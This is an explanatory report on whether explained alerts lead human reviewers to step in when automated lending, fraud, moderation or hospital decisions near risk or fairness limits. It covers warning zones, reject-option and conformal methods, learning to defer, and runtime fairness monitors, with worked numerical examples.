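# Explained alerts: whether they get people to step in when automated decisions near risk or fairness limits

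## What an explained alert is and what has to go right for it to work

An explained alert is a message warning a person that an automated decision, or the system making such decisions, is near a limit, with an explanation of why the model produced its output. Banks, employers, payment firms and hospitals use software to approve loans, rank job applicants, block card transactions and sort patients by urgency. Many of them promise that a person will step in when a decision looks risky or when results start to differ too much between groups. Explained alerts are a common way to keep that promise. A monitoring program tracks measures of risk and fairness, and when one nears its limit, the program sends an alert to a reviewer, who may let the decision stand or change it.

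People discussing these alerts often treat three questions as one: whether the reviewer notices the alert in time, whether the explanation improves the reviewer's judgement, and whether the reviewer has the power to act. The answers can differ. For example, a bank can send prompt, well-explained alerts to someone who isn't allowed to overturn decisions.

### From a score to a decision

Most automated decisions of this kind start with a score. A model uses what the organisation knows about a case, such as an applicant's income, debts and payment history, to produce a number, often the estimated probability of a bad outcome. The organisation then picks a cut-off and treats cases on either side of it differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe this method in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023).

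Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A model predicts each applicant's chance of default, and the lender declines anyone whose predicted chance is 20% or more. That 20% is the lender's risk limit, the score at which the automated decision about an individual applicant changes.

The best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If turning away a good borrower and lending to a bad one did equal damage, the best cut-off would be a 50% risk of default. A lender usually loses much more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, so it sets a lower cut-off. Lending to applicants with a true risk of 20% breaks even if one default loses as much as four repaid loans earn. The limit therefore reflects a business judgement about costs. Applicants at 19.8% and 20.2% get opposite decisions even though they are practically the same risk.

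The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, built a research prototype much like this lender's system, using 1.3 million past loans from the American company Lending Club and a cut-off of 23%. On loans from 2018, which the model had not seen in training, a randomly chosen defaulter got a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. The raw probabilities differed from the actual default rates by about 29 percentage points on average, so a 20% limit on them would not have matched a 20% risk of default. Tiwari rescaled the probabilities, which reduced the average gap to about 6 points.

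This is the reason for a warning zone, a range of values around a limit in which cases go to a person. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes about the simplest version, with three risk bands, which lead to approval, review and rejection. The hypothetical lender might send everyone between 18% and 22% to a reviewer and leave the rest to the software.

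### One applicant and ten thousand

The lender also has a fairness limit, which is the largest difference between groups that an organisation or a law tolerates. For this lender, the limit is a gap of 5 percentage points between the approval rates of two groups of applicants, such as men and women.

Regulators have considered the same figure. Under a draft rule for life insurers in Colorado, which the law firm Locke Lord (2023) reproduced, an insurer would have had to compare approval rates across applicants' estimated race and ethnicity. Only a statistically significant difference of five percentage points or more would have led to further testing. The Colorado Division of Insurance had not adopted the testing rules in time for the insurers' reports due in December 2024, according to its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*.

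A fairness limit differs from a risk limit because it applies to the whole month's decisions, so a reviewer who sees cases one by one cannot see the disparity. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply in a month, and the lender approves 4,000 of the men (80%) and 3,700 of the women (74%). The gap is 6 points, which is over the limit. The file of each of the 1,300 declined women contains a score of 20% or more and the reasons for it, just like the file of a declined man. Approving 50 more women would bring the gap back to 5 points, but nothing in the files identifies which 50.

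Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, give an example from content moderation of a pattern that no single moderation notice could reveal. They analysed the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025 and found that software consistently made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German, the share fluctuated and often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it approached 100%.

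The two kinds of limit therefore call for two kinds of oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call real-time and systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, a person stops or changes individual outputs before they take effect. In systemic oversight, a person watches a system's results in aggregate and changes or halts the system. An applicant at 21% calls for real-time oversight, while a 6-point gap in approval rates calls for systemic oversight. By the time the lender can measure the gap, most of the decisions behind it have already reached the applicants, so systemic oversight mainly protects later applicants.

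### What the explanation contains

Knowing that an applicant scored 21% is little help in deciding whether that score is right. Explainable AI is a family of methods meant to help with this, and explained alerts mostly use two of them. A feature attribution divides the score among the model's inputs. For example, it might attribute 6 of the applicant's 21 points to heavy existing debt. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. If the applicant had asked for $9,000 instead of $12,000, for instance, the score would have been 19% and the loan would have been approved.

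In CredWise, the reviewer gets the corrected probability, the inputs that pushed it up or down according to SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values from game theory), and the relevant passages of the lending policy. The reviewer then makes the final decision. Tiwari tested the prediction model, the document search and the other software components separately, then checked whether every part of one applicant's full file was present and valid. None of the study's seven research questions is about how well reviewers decide using such a file.

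Both types of explanation describe what the model did, which may not be enough to show a reviewer whether the decision was right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns that such methods mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limitations in unusual cases, where a human check matters most. If the model counts a loan that the applicant repaid last week, an attribution will correctly report that debt raised her score, but the reviewer will still have to find out that the loan has been repaid.

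### The chain from signal to effect

Suppose a value really has come near a limit and the automated decision really is one that a person ought to change. For the alert to make a difference, six more things have to go right:

1. The monitor detects that the value is near the limit.
2. The alert reaches a reviewer.
3. The reviewer notices it.
4. The reviewer judges the case correctly.
5. The reviewer has the authority to act on that judgement.
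6. The reviewer acts before the decision takes effect.

For a fairness alert, the last step means changing the system before it makes many more decisions of the same kind.

Each step can fail in its own way. People who receive many unimportant alerts become less responsive to all of them and stop noticing them, which is known as alert fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, impairs judgement. Oversight can also be nominal, meaning that a person has formal authority but does not or cannot change outcomes. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could formally overrule it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even forbade them from doing so.

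If each of the six links holds 90% of the time and they fail independently, all six hold together about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Of 100 decisions that a person ought to change, about 47 would go through unchanged, even though no single link looks bad. Making one link perfect, for example by having reviewers who never misjudge a case, would raise the success rate only to about 59%. To catch 90 of the 100, every link would have to hold more than 98% of the time.

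The 90% figure and the assumption that links fail independently are both illustrative. In practice, failures probably cluster, since an overloaded reviewer misses alerts, misjudges cases and runs late on the same afternoon. Clustering raises the overall success rate, because several failures then fall on one case instead of ruining several. The chain would succeed 90% of the time if the failures always coincided, but only 40% if they never did. Measuring each link separately doesn't show where in that range an organisation falls, so it has to follow cases from beginning to end.

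### A number sets off the alert

In most designs, the explanation can affect only what the reviewer does after the first three links. A monitored number crosses a threshold, and the software sends the message with the explanation either included or available with a click.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Comparing a number with a threshold is among the most common ways to detect a problem, and software then sends the alerts automatically. Feature attributions appear much less often, and when they do, people frequently use them at the analysis stage to work out the cause of a problem that another method has already flagged.

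The monitor that Baumeister and colleagues built can issue warnings without information about why any applicant got a particular score. A user writes the fairness limit as a rule, which for the lender would be "warn when the two approval rates differ by more than 0.05". The program recalculates both rates as decisions come in and warns the user as soon as the gap exceeds the limit. Its screen plots the gap over time, with a dashed line at the limit and a red bar at each violation. Because the warning comes only once the gap is too wide, a lender that wants an earlier warning has to set a lower limit, such as 0.04.

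A better explanation therefore cannot help with a case that never sets off an alert. Suppose an applicant's true risk is 40%, but the model, misled by an odd employment record, scores it at 9%. That score is far outside the warning zone, so the software approves the loan and nobody reads the explanation. Warning zones catch only the cases that the model scores as borderline, so they miss its other errors. The EDPS adds that organisations tend to assume a system will hand over to a person in atypical situations, but many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities.

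Some monitors are an exception to the usual order because they track the attributions themselves. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops a detector that compares how much each input contributes to the predictions now with how much it contributed before. This kind of monitor can detect changes that cancel out in the scores. If income starts pushing scores down by 3 points and debt starts pushing them up by 3, the scores stay the same, and a monitor that tracks only scores misses the change. Even so, a statistical comparison triggers the alert before anyone has read an explanation.

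Researchers know a fair amount about whether monitors detect problems, but much less about what people do after an alert arrives. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, only nine report a test in live operation, and two report a study with users.

### Better judgement or just more overrides

The chain counts only the errors that reviewers fail to correct. Reviewers can also do damage, by changing decisions that were right. An organisation that wants to know whether explained alerts work therefore has to look at both, and a plain count of overrides hides the difference. (The word "override" itself needs care. It can mean a decision that departs from the model's output or the dismissal of an alert, which are close to opposites. Here it means departing from the output.)

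Suppose a reviewer at the lender handles 100 flagged cases, and the model is wrong in 20 of them. Without explanations, the reviewer overrides 20 decisions, of which 10 were wrong and 10 were right. With explanations, the reviewer overrides 40, of which 15 were wrong and 25 were right. It would be true to report to management that the reviewer now catches 50% more errors. But the reviewer also wrongly overrides 15 more good decisions, so the number of cases that end correctly drops from 80 to 70. The reviewer is about as good as before at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but overrides more readily. If the explanations had improved the reviewer's judgement, the reviewer might have caught the same 15 errors while overriding no more than 10 good decisions.

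Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar operators, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how readily the reviewer overrides, whether or not the output is wrong. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for applying both measures to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which overrides were right.

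Advice can change how readily people decide without making them any better at it, whether or not it comes with an explanation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence before answering yes than people who worked alone, and the estimated shift was largest among those who also got an explanation. Advice did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the shift. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not protect them against the shift. The task was very different from reviewing loan files, and the experiment measured readiness to say a theme was present, not readiness to overrule a machine.

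## Deciding which individual cases go to a person

A lender that wants a person to review borderline applications has to choose a risk limit and a warning zone around it, and can derive both from costs.

### Deriving the limit and the zone from costs

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit of profit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If an applicant's chance of default is p, approving the loan earns an average of (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p. Declining earns nothing, so the lender does better to decline once p exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the lender lost 9 units on each default, the limit would be 10%.

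The width of the zone depends on what the software's mistakes cost. If an applicant's risk of default is p, approving has an expected cost of 4p, from the loss if the applicant defaults. Declining has an expected cost of 1 − p, from the profit forgone if the applicant would have repaid. The software picks the cheaper option, so the expected cost of leaving a case to it is the smaller of the two: 0.2 units for an applicant at 5% risk, 0.8 at 20% and 0.4 at 60%. This cost is highest at the 20% limit, so cases near the limit are the natural ones to review.

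Suppose a review costs 0.7 units and the reviewer is always right. A review is then worthwhile when the smaller of 4p and 1 − p is above 0.7, which means p is between 17.5% and 30%. This zone extends 2.5 points below the limit and 10 points above it, because the expected cost rises four times as fast below the limit as it falls above it. With these costs, a symmetrical zone of 18% to 22% would leave out many declined applicants whose cases are worth reviewing.

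The zone shrinks quickly once reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time, whatever the truth about the applicant, a review costs 0.7 + 0.05 × (4p + 1 − p) and is worthwhile only when p is between about 19.5% and 21.7%. At an error rate of 6.25%, the zone disappears.

No reviewer can foresee defaults that well, but 0.7 units is also a very high price for a review. If a good loan earned $600, each review would cost $420. At $30 a review (0.05 units), a reviewer who was wrong 20% of the time would be worth consulting on every applicant whose default risk was between about 7% and 47%. A lender that doesn't know its reviewers' error rate can't know how wide its zone should be. The calculation also assumes that reviewers do equally well on every case, which is generous because the cases that are hard for a model are probably often hard for people too.

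Reviewers can do better than the model mainly when they have information it lacks. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes the traffic-light systems that German banks use. Green means approval and red means rejection, while yellow cases go to risk analysts, who make the final decision. The analysts can consider circumstances the rules handle badly, such as a temporary fall in income during parental leave or a property that could serve as collateral.

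### From the zone to a workload

The reviewers' workload depends on how many applicants fall inside the zone, not just on how wide the zone is. If 8% of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants fall inside it and each review takes 12 minutes, the reviews take 160 hours a month, or about one full-time job. When most applicants are low-risk, lowering the bottom edge by a point adds more work than raising the top edge by the same amount.

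When the team's hours are fixed, reviewing one case means losing the benefit of reviewing another that has to wait. The size of that loss changes through the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accordingly treats the burden of sending a case to an expert as dependent on how busy the experts are.

In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated alerts for suspicious payments on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if no analyst has dealt with it by then. They compared a fixed alert threshold plus automatic blocking of the highest scores to a threshold that rose as the queue grew.

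The fixed rule did better with six analysts, losing 12% of the victims' money compared with 22% for the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, both rules lost a little under a third of the money, although 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired unreviewed, compared with 12% for the queue-aware rule. Only 2% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when the six analysts' hours matched when payments arrived, compared with 52% when the same hours were spread evenly over the day.

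### Distance from the limit and Chow's rule

The simplest way to choose cases is by their distance from the limit, for example by sending a person every case that scores between 18% and 22%. This needs only a score and two fixed cut-offs, but it guarantees nothing about errors or workload.

The cost calculation above is a form of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed for classifiers that may decline to answer, an option researchers call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard version for two outcomes, in which either kind of error costs 1 and a review costs c. The software decides alone when the probability of an outcome is below c or above 1 − c, and a person decides the rest. If c is 0.2, people review cases with probabilities between 20% and 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review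 cost vary from case to case, which would suit a lender whose self-employed applicants send in lengthy accounts to review.

Chow's rule guarantees the lowest expected cost of any rule based on the same information. But it needs a cost for every outcome, including a review, and exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to obtain in practice. For organisations that can't assign a cost to a review, *MOBA* (2019) describes an alternative by Pietraszek that needs only the costs of errors. It minimises those costs while keeping the share of cases sent to people below a cap, such as the lender's 8%.

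### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from an acceptable error rate rather than costs. For each case, it produces a set of possible outcomes built to contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the formal definition.

In one version, the lender looks separately at the scores of defaulters and repayers among past loans that the model did not see in training. Suppose that 90% of the defaulters scored 12% or more and 90% of the repayers scored 28% or less. (The real procedure adds a small correction for sample size.) A new applicant at 8% looks only like a repayer, so the set is "repay" and the software approves the loan. An applicant at 35% looks only like a defaulter, so the software declines the loan. An applicant at 21% could be either, so the set contains both outcomes and the case goes to a person.

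This version guarantees that, on average, no more than about 10% of future defaulters will get a loan without a review. Its advantage over Chow's rule is that the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. But the guarantee requires future applicants to resemble past ones, so a recession could break it. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) points to another requirement, that each case has one correct answer. That may not hold in hiring, where competent people disagree about the best candidate.

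Conformal prediction doesn't limit the workload either. With a weak model, defaulters and repayers have such similar scores that most applicants end up in the zone. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) applied the method to 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, predicting whether the court had found a violation. If the method left only one possible outcome, the case was decided automatically. If it left two, the case went to lawyers for review. After tuning, the system was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided alone, and 96.3% of its would-be errors went to review. Only 0.5% of all cases were both automated and wrong. These figures imply that the system decided only about 16% of the cases itself. Sending a random 84% to review would have caught 84% of the errors, so the selection helped, but by less than the 96.3% figure suggests. Saka works for JudicialMind,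 a legal-AI company.

The 90% is also an average over all cases, including those that go to review. With only two possible outcomes, a set containing both always includes the true one, so every error occurs in a case that the software decides alone. If exactly 90% of sets contain the true outcome and half the cases go to review, 20% of the automated decisions are wrong.

Coverage can also be much lower in particular groups than it is on average. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *SAGE-CP*, proved that if a group makes up a share π of cases and the overall guarantee is 90%, coverage in that group can fall as low as 1 − 0.1/π. That is 60% for a group that makes up a quarter of applicants, and zero for one that makes up a tenth. They tested this on image classifiers that used one model for easy images and additional models for hard ones. Overall coverage was 90%, but it averaged 62% on the worse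 route. Setting a separate threshold for each route raised that to 89% but made the prediction sets somewhat larger, which for a lender would mean more reviews.

### Disagreement among models

A lender can also run several models and send a case to a person when their scores differ widely. Suppose three models score an applicant at 4%, 6% and 35%. The average, 15%, is outside a review zone of 18% to 22%, but the spread is a good reason for a person to check the case.

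*From Debate to Decision* (2026) combines this idea with conformal prediction. Several language models debate a question, and the system pools their probabilities to build a set of plausible answers. When the models are split, the second-best answer keeps enough probability to stay in the set, and a person gets the case along with the remaining options. The conformal step supplies the usual average guarantee, which disagreement alone doesn't provide. The approach needs models that make different mistakes, because three models trained on the same old loans may agree on a wrong answer.

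### Learning to defer

The methods so far choose cases that are difficult for the model, but don't account for whether a person would do any better. Learning to defer adds a second model that estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right. The basic rule assigns each case to the reviewer or the original model, whichever is more likely to be correct.

Suppose the lender's model is 85% likely to be right about each of two applicants, one self-employed and one a recent graduate. If reviewers are right about 95% of self-employed applicants and 70% of graduates, only the self-employed applicant should go to a person. With enough data and unlimited reviewer time, the method converges on the assignment with the fewest errors.

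Data on the reviewers is hard to get. Earlier methods for teams assumed that every reviewer had judged every training case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) developed a version that needs only one reviewer's judgement per case and accounts for unequal error costs and each reviewer's capacity. They tested it on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank-account applications, with a team of nine simulated analysts.

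In one typical setting, with a missed fraud counting as 1, errors added up to 4.58 per 100 alerts when the model decided everything, 4.0 when the alerts were split at random between the model and the analysts, and 3.4 under the new method. In one of the six settings, the new method did no better than random assignment.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. They simulated reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire. In one example, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% before falling towards 50%. Their system counts the cases a reviewer has already handled and may leave a hard case to the model late in a session. It beat methods that assumed constant accuracy,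 but no real reviewers took part. If real reviewers tire similarly, widening the warning zone raises their error rate, which makes a narrower zone the better choice.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

A cost-based limit works only if a score of 20% means a 20% risk of default. Suppose applicants who score 20% default 12% of the time. Lending to them would earn an average of 1 − 5 × 0.12 = 0.4 units each, but the lender turns them away. The warning zone is also in the wrong place, because applicants whose true risk is 20% score higher and may get an automatic refusal.

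A hospital risk score can be far from the actual probability of harm. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained the model on data rebalanced so that half the examples ended in deterioration, far more than on a real ward. In a test on 1.8 million admissions, only 9% of scores of 93 or more were followed by deterioration within 24 hours. The score can still rank patients well, but a hospital has to set its alert limit from observed rates like this one. At 9%, alerts are worth sending only if catching one deterioration justifies about ten unnecessary checks.

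Some models rarely produce mid-range probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* reports that the language model Qwen3-14B, when asked to predict review scores, gave one answer a probability near 1 and the others probabilities near 0. A warning zone based on such probabilities would contain almost no cases, even if many of the answers were wrong.

Later processing can also make reasonable scores less accurate. When Saka ran a language model's scores for separate facts through a chain of formulas for combining evidence, the average gap between stated and actual probabilities rose from about 16 points to 46. The system's ability to rank cases barely changed, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the larger gap.

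The usual remedy is to group past cases by score, compare each group's score with its actual default rate, and rescale the scores, as Tiwari did for CredWise. But a lender can do this only for the loans it made, because it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Its scores are therefore hardest to check above the limit.

### Errors far from the limit

The main objection to warning zones is that they miss confident errors, such as the 9% score for an applicant whose true risk is 40%. Such errors can occur even when the probabilities are accurate on average. In the eCART test, 48% of the scores recorded in the 24 hours before a death or a move to intensive care were below 93, the lower of the two alert thresholds.

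Better selection methods only partly solve this. Learning to defer could in principle send a reviewer a case the model is confident about, if the reviewer tends to do better on that type of applicant. But in the fraud experiment, a separate model had already chosen which applications raised alerts, so the analysts never saw the frauds it missed.

The usual response is to also review a random sample of cases from outside the zone. The lender has 9,200 such cases a month. Reviewing 2% of them would add 184 cases and about 37 hours of work, increasing the reviewers' workload by nearly a quarter. If 1% of the decisions outside the zone are wrong, the sample will include about two of the 92 errors, and no one will review the other 90.

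Random sampling therefore measures how often confident errors occur, but it catches very few of them. A precise estimate also takes many months. Two errors in 184 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%, and in roughly one month in six the sample would contain no errors. After a year at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 0.6% to 1.5%. The sample can also reveal patterns, such as several errors involving the same kind of employment record, and the lender can then write a rule that sends similar cases to a person.

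A test that takes less work looks only at cases just outside the zone. It shows whether the limit is in the right place but gives no information about errors further away. U.S. Bank did this with its money-laundering alerts, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Investigators reviewed samples of transactions just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011 the bank's staff concluded that about half of those reviewed over the past year had led the bank to file a suspicious activity report with the government. That was strong evidence for lowering the thresholds, which some employees wanted to do, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

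### Limits that move to save work

U.S. Bank capped its monitoring software at a fixed number of alerts, and FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps so it could employ fewer investigators. In 2012, the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee's notes said the number of alerts reviewed was "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. A later review, covering mostly six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the caps had hidden. FinCEN fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

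A cap on reviews can be acceptable. Pietraszek's method, for example, uses one to choose the most valuable cases within a known capacity. U.S. Bank, however, kept its caps after its own tests had shown how much it was missing because of them.

Even when the law requires a person to review flagged cases, whoever sets the limit controls how many cases are flagged. In Germany, tax officials must manually check the cases that the authorities' risk-management system identifies as risky, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. The technical details of these systems are secret, so taxpayers cannot see where the limits are.

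Raising an alert threshold can look like a minor adjustment, especially when a vendor supplies the thresholds with the software. A hospital that found eCART's alerts too frequent could raise the threshold from 93 to 97. In the validation data, this reduces the share of scores recorded before a patient deteriorated that would trigger an alert from 52% to 39%. To keep such changes from going unnoticed, an organisation can require approval from someone who doesn't manage the review team's workload and sample the cases that the new threshold leaves out.

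## Detecting that a system is nearing a fairness limit

A fairness limit applies to totals over many applicants, so a program has to count the decisions for each group, compare the counts and send an alert when the difference gets too large. The organisation first has to choose what to compare, because the same month of decisions can break one fairness limit and comply with others.

### Four measures of the same month

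In the earlier example, the lender approved 4,000 of 5,000 men and 3,700 of 5,000 women in a month. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone also knew which applicants would repay a loan:

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 4,000 of 5,000 (80%) | 3,700 of 5,000 (74%) | 6 points |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 3,060 of 3,400 (90%) | 0 |
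| Approved, of those who would default | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 640 of 1,600 (40%) | 0 |

Demographic parity compares the share of men approved with the share of women approved. The men's rate is 6 points higher, which exceeds the lender's 5-point limit.

The four-fifths rule compares the same rates as a ratio. It comes from 1978 American hiring guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 74/80, or 0.925, so it passes easily. Ratios are stricter than differences when few people succeed. An employer that hires 10% of men and 6% of women has a gap of only 4 points, but a ratio of 0.6.

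Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay: P(approved | man, would repay) − P(approved | woman, would repay). Equalized odds requires this difference to be small, along with the matching difference among applicants who would default. The lender meets both standards exactly.

The 6-point gap arises entirely because 80% of the men and only 68% of the women in this example would repay. People who think a lender should just treat equally reliable borrowers alike will see nothing wrong with these decisions. Others may still want the lender to limit the gap because they think the difference in repayment itself reflects past unfairness, such as unequal pay. Someone has to settle this disagreement before choosing what to monitor, because monitoring can't settle it.

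### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The lender can calculate demographic parity and the four-fifths ratio on the day it makes its decisions. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on who would repay. The lender learns this about approved applicants when their loans end, but it never learns it about declined applicants, so it cannot know that 400 of the men and 340 of the women it declined in the table would have repaid.

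Delays also affect monitoring outside lending. Baumeister and colleagues applied their monitor to past data from COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Comparing error rates between groups requires following people for up to two years after they receive a score. An alert based on those error rates could therefore concern decisions a court made two years earlier.

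A lender can fill the gap in its data by approving a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* describes this option and warns of its economic and social costs. If the lender in the table approved a random 2% of the people it would otherwise decline, it would make 46 extra loans a month, of which about 31 would default. Using the earlier figures of a $600 profit on a repaid loan and a $2,400 loss on a default, the sample would cost about $66,000 a month and leave some people with debts they can't repay.

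### From a stream of decisions to an alert

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while the system is in use. Baumeister and colleagues built a monitor called FairMon, which uses the specification language RTLola and works in four steps.

Decisions first arrive as a stream of records, either from a file or from a live database. Each record contains the decision and the person's group. FairMon then estimates a conditional probability for each group, such as the share of women whom the lender approved. It can use the whole history or a moving window, such as the last 30 days. A trigger compares the difference between the groups with the limit, and the rule takes one line:

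`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > 0.05`

Here `a` stands for approval, `g` for membership of one group and `¬g` for everyone else. Short rules like this one matter because a mistake in a rule can produce wrong alerts, or none, without anyone noticing. The new notation cut the COMPAS rule from 30 lines to 13. A live plot shows the values and marks every violation.

The choice of time window affects what a monitor can find. In the Google Play data for December 2025, FairMon calculated the daily share of automated moderation decisions for each language. From these figures, Baumeister and colleagues could see that people moderated more of the German content than of the Italian or English, except at weekends. A single figure for the month would have hidden this weekly pattern. The researchers suggest that the store may have too few moderators fluent in some languages. The finding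 concerns how the store made its decisions, and the data don't show whether German speakers got worse ones.

Any monitor of this kind can raise false alarms when it has seen few cases. Suppose the lender has seen four applicants from a small group and approved one, an approval rate of 25%. FairMon lets the user add a prior, a starting estimate with a weight. With a prior of 75% and a weight of 20, the program acts as if it had already seen 20 applicants and 15 approvals. Its estimate becomes 16/24, or 67%, which makes a false alarm less likely. But if the group's true rate is 60%, the estimate after 20 real applicants will still be around 67%, so the prior also delays a justified alarm.

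### Intervals that hold at every look

How much chance matters depends on what the limit covers. If it covers the decisions the lender made this month, the lender can calculate the gap exactly. But an organisation usually also wants to know whether its system tends to produce a gap, since that gap will continue next month. Chance matters here because even a perfectly even-handed system will show some difference in any particular month.

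Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that report an interval instead of a single number. After each new event, the monitor updates its estimate of the fairness gap and the margin of error around it, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate.

Checking a 95% confidence interval repeatedly makes an error more likely. The interval is wrong 5% of the time if a lender checks it once. If the lender calculates a new one from new data each month, at least one of the 12 will be wrong in about 46% of years. If it keeps adding to the same data instead, the checks overlap and errors build up more slowly, but 20 evenly spaced checks still raise the chance of at least one error to about 25%. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that a monitor using such intervals forever would almost certainly be wrong at some point.

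The remedy is a wider interval with a stronger guarantee, namely a 95% chance that it contains the true value at every look. For a single approval rate after n decisions, with an allowed error probability δ, Cano and colleagues give these margins:

- one look: √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)
- every look: √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln n / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / n)

With δ at 5%, constant monitoring roughly doubles the margin, from 4.3 to 9.4 points after 1,000 decisions and from 1.4 to 3.1 points after 10,000.

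Both formulas assume that the approval rate is constant and that decisions don't influence one another. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants in one long phase and 10% in the next, and switches rarely. A monitor with data from only the first phase would estimate a long-run rate near 90%, with a narrow margin of error, although the true rate is 50%. Monitors that allow for such dependence need far more data. In one simulated lending test, Henzinger and colleagues gave the monitor no access to applicants' credit scores and used a very cautious estimate of how long past events influence later ones. The monitor would have needed about a trillion observations, or millions of years of data at 10,000 applications a month, to reduce its margin for demographic parity to 10 points.

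Lending decisions can also change the people who apply later. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that satisfies equal opportunity but lends to more people in a disadvantaged group who then default. Those defaults lower the group's average credit score and widen the gap between the two groups. The paper's monitor tracks this gap instead of the gap in approvals. It assumes that repayments are known immediately and that the effect of each one on a credit score is also known, which are generous assumptions for real loans.

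### How early a warning can come

Suppose the lender approves 60% of a larger group and 56% of a smaller one that supplies 15% of its 10,000 monthly applicants. The true gap is 4 points, one below the limit. After N applicants, the margin of an ordinary 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 0.85N + 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.15N).

A margin of error of 5 points takes about 2,960 applicants, or nine days. A margin of 1 point takes about 74,000, or over seven months, because making an estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as much data. The smaller group accounts for about 85% of the uncertainty, so adding applicants from the larger group barely reduces it.

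Those times assume that the lender looks only once. With the formulas from Cano and colleagues, a 5-point margin takes about five weeks for one look, but about five and a half months for an interval that holds at every look. These formulas allow for the greatest possible variation in the decisions, so sharper ones would need less data.

After nine days, an observed gap of 4 points could mean a true gap anywhere from 1 point in the other direction to 9 points. Waiting for a 1-point margin of error doesn't help if the gap is growing. If it grew from 4 points by a point a month, it would cross the limit after one month and pass 11 points by the time the measurement was that precise. The measurement would also be out of date, because the average over those seven months would still be below 8 points.

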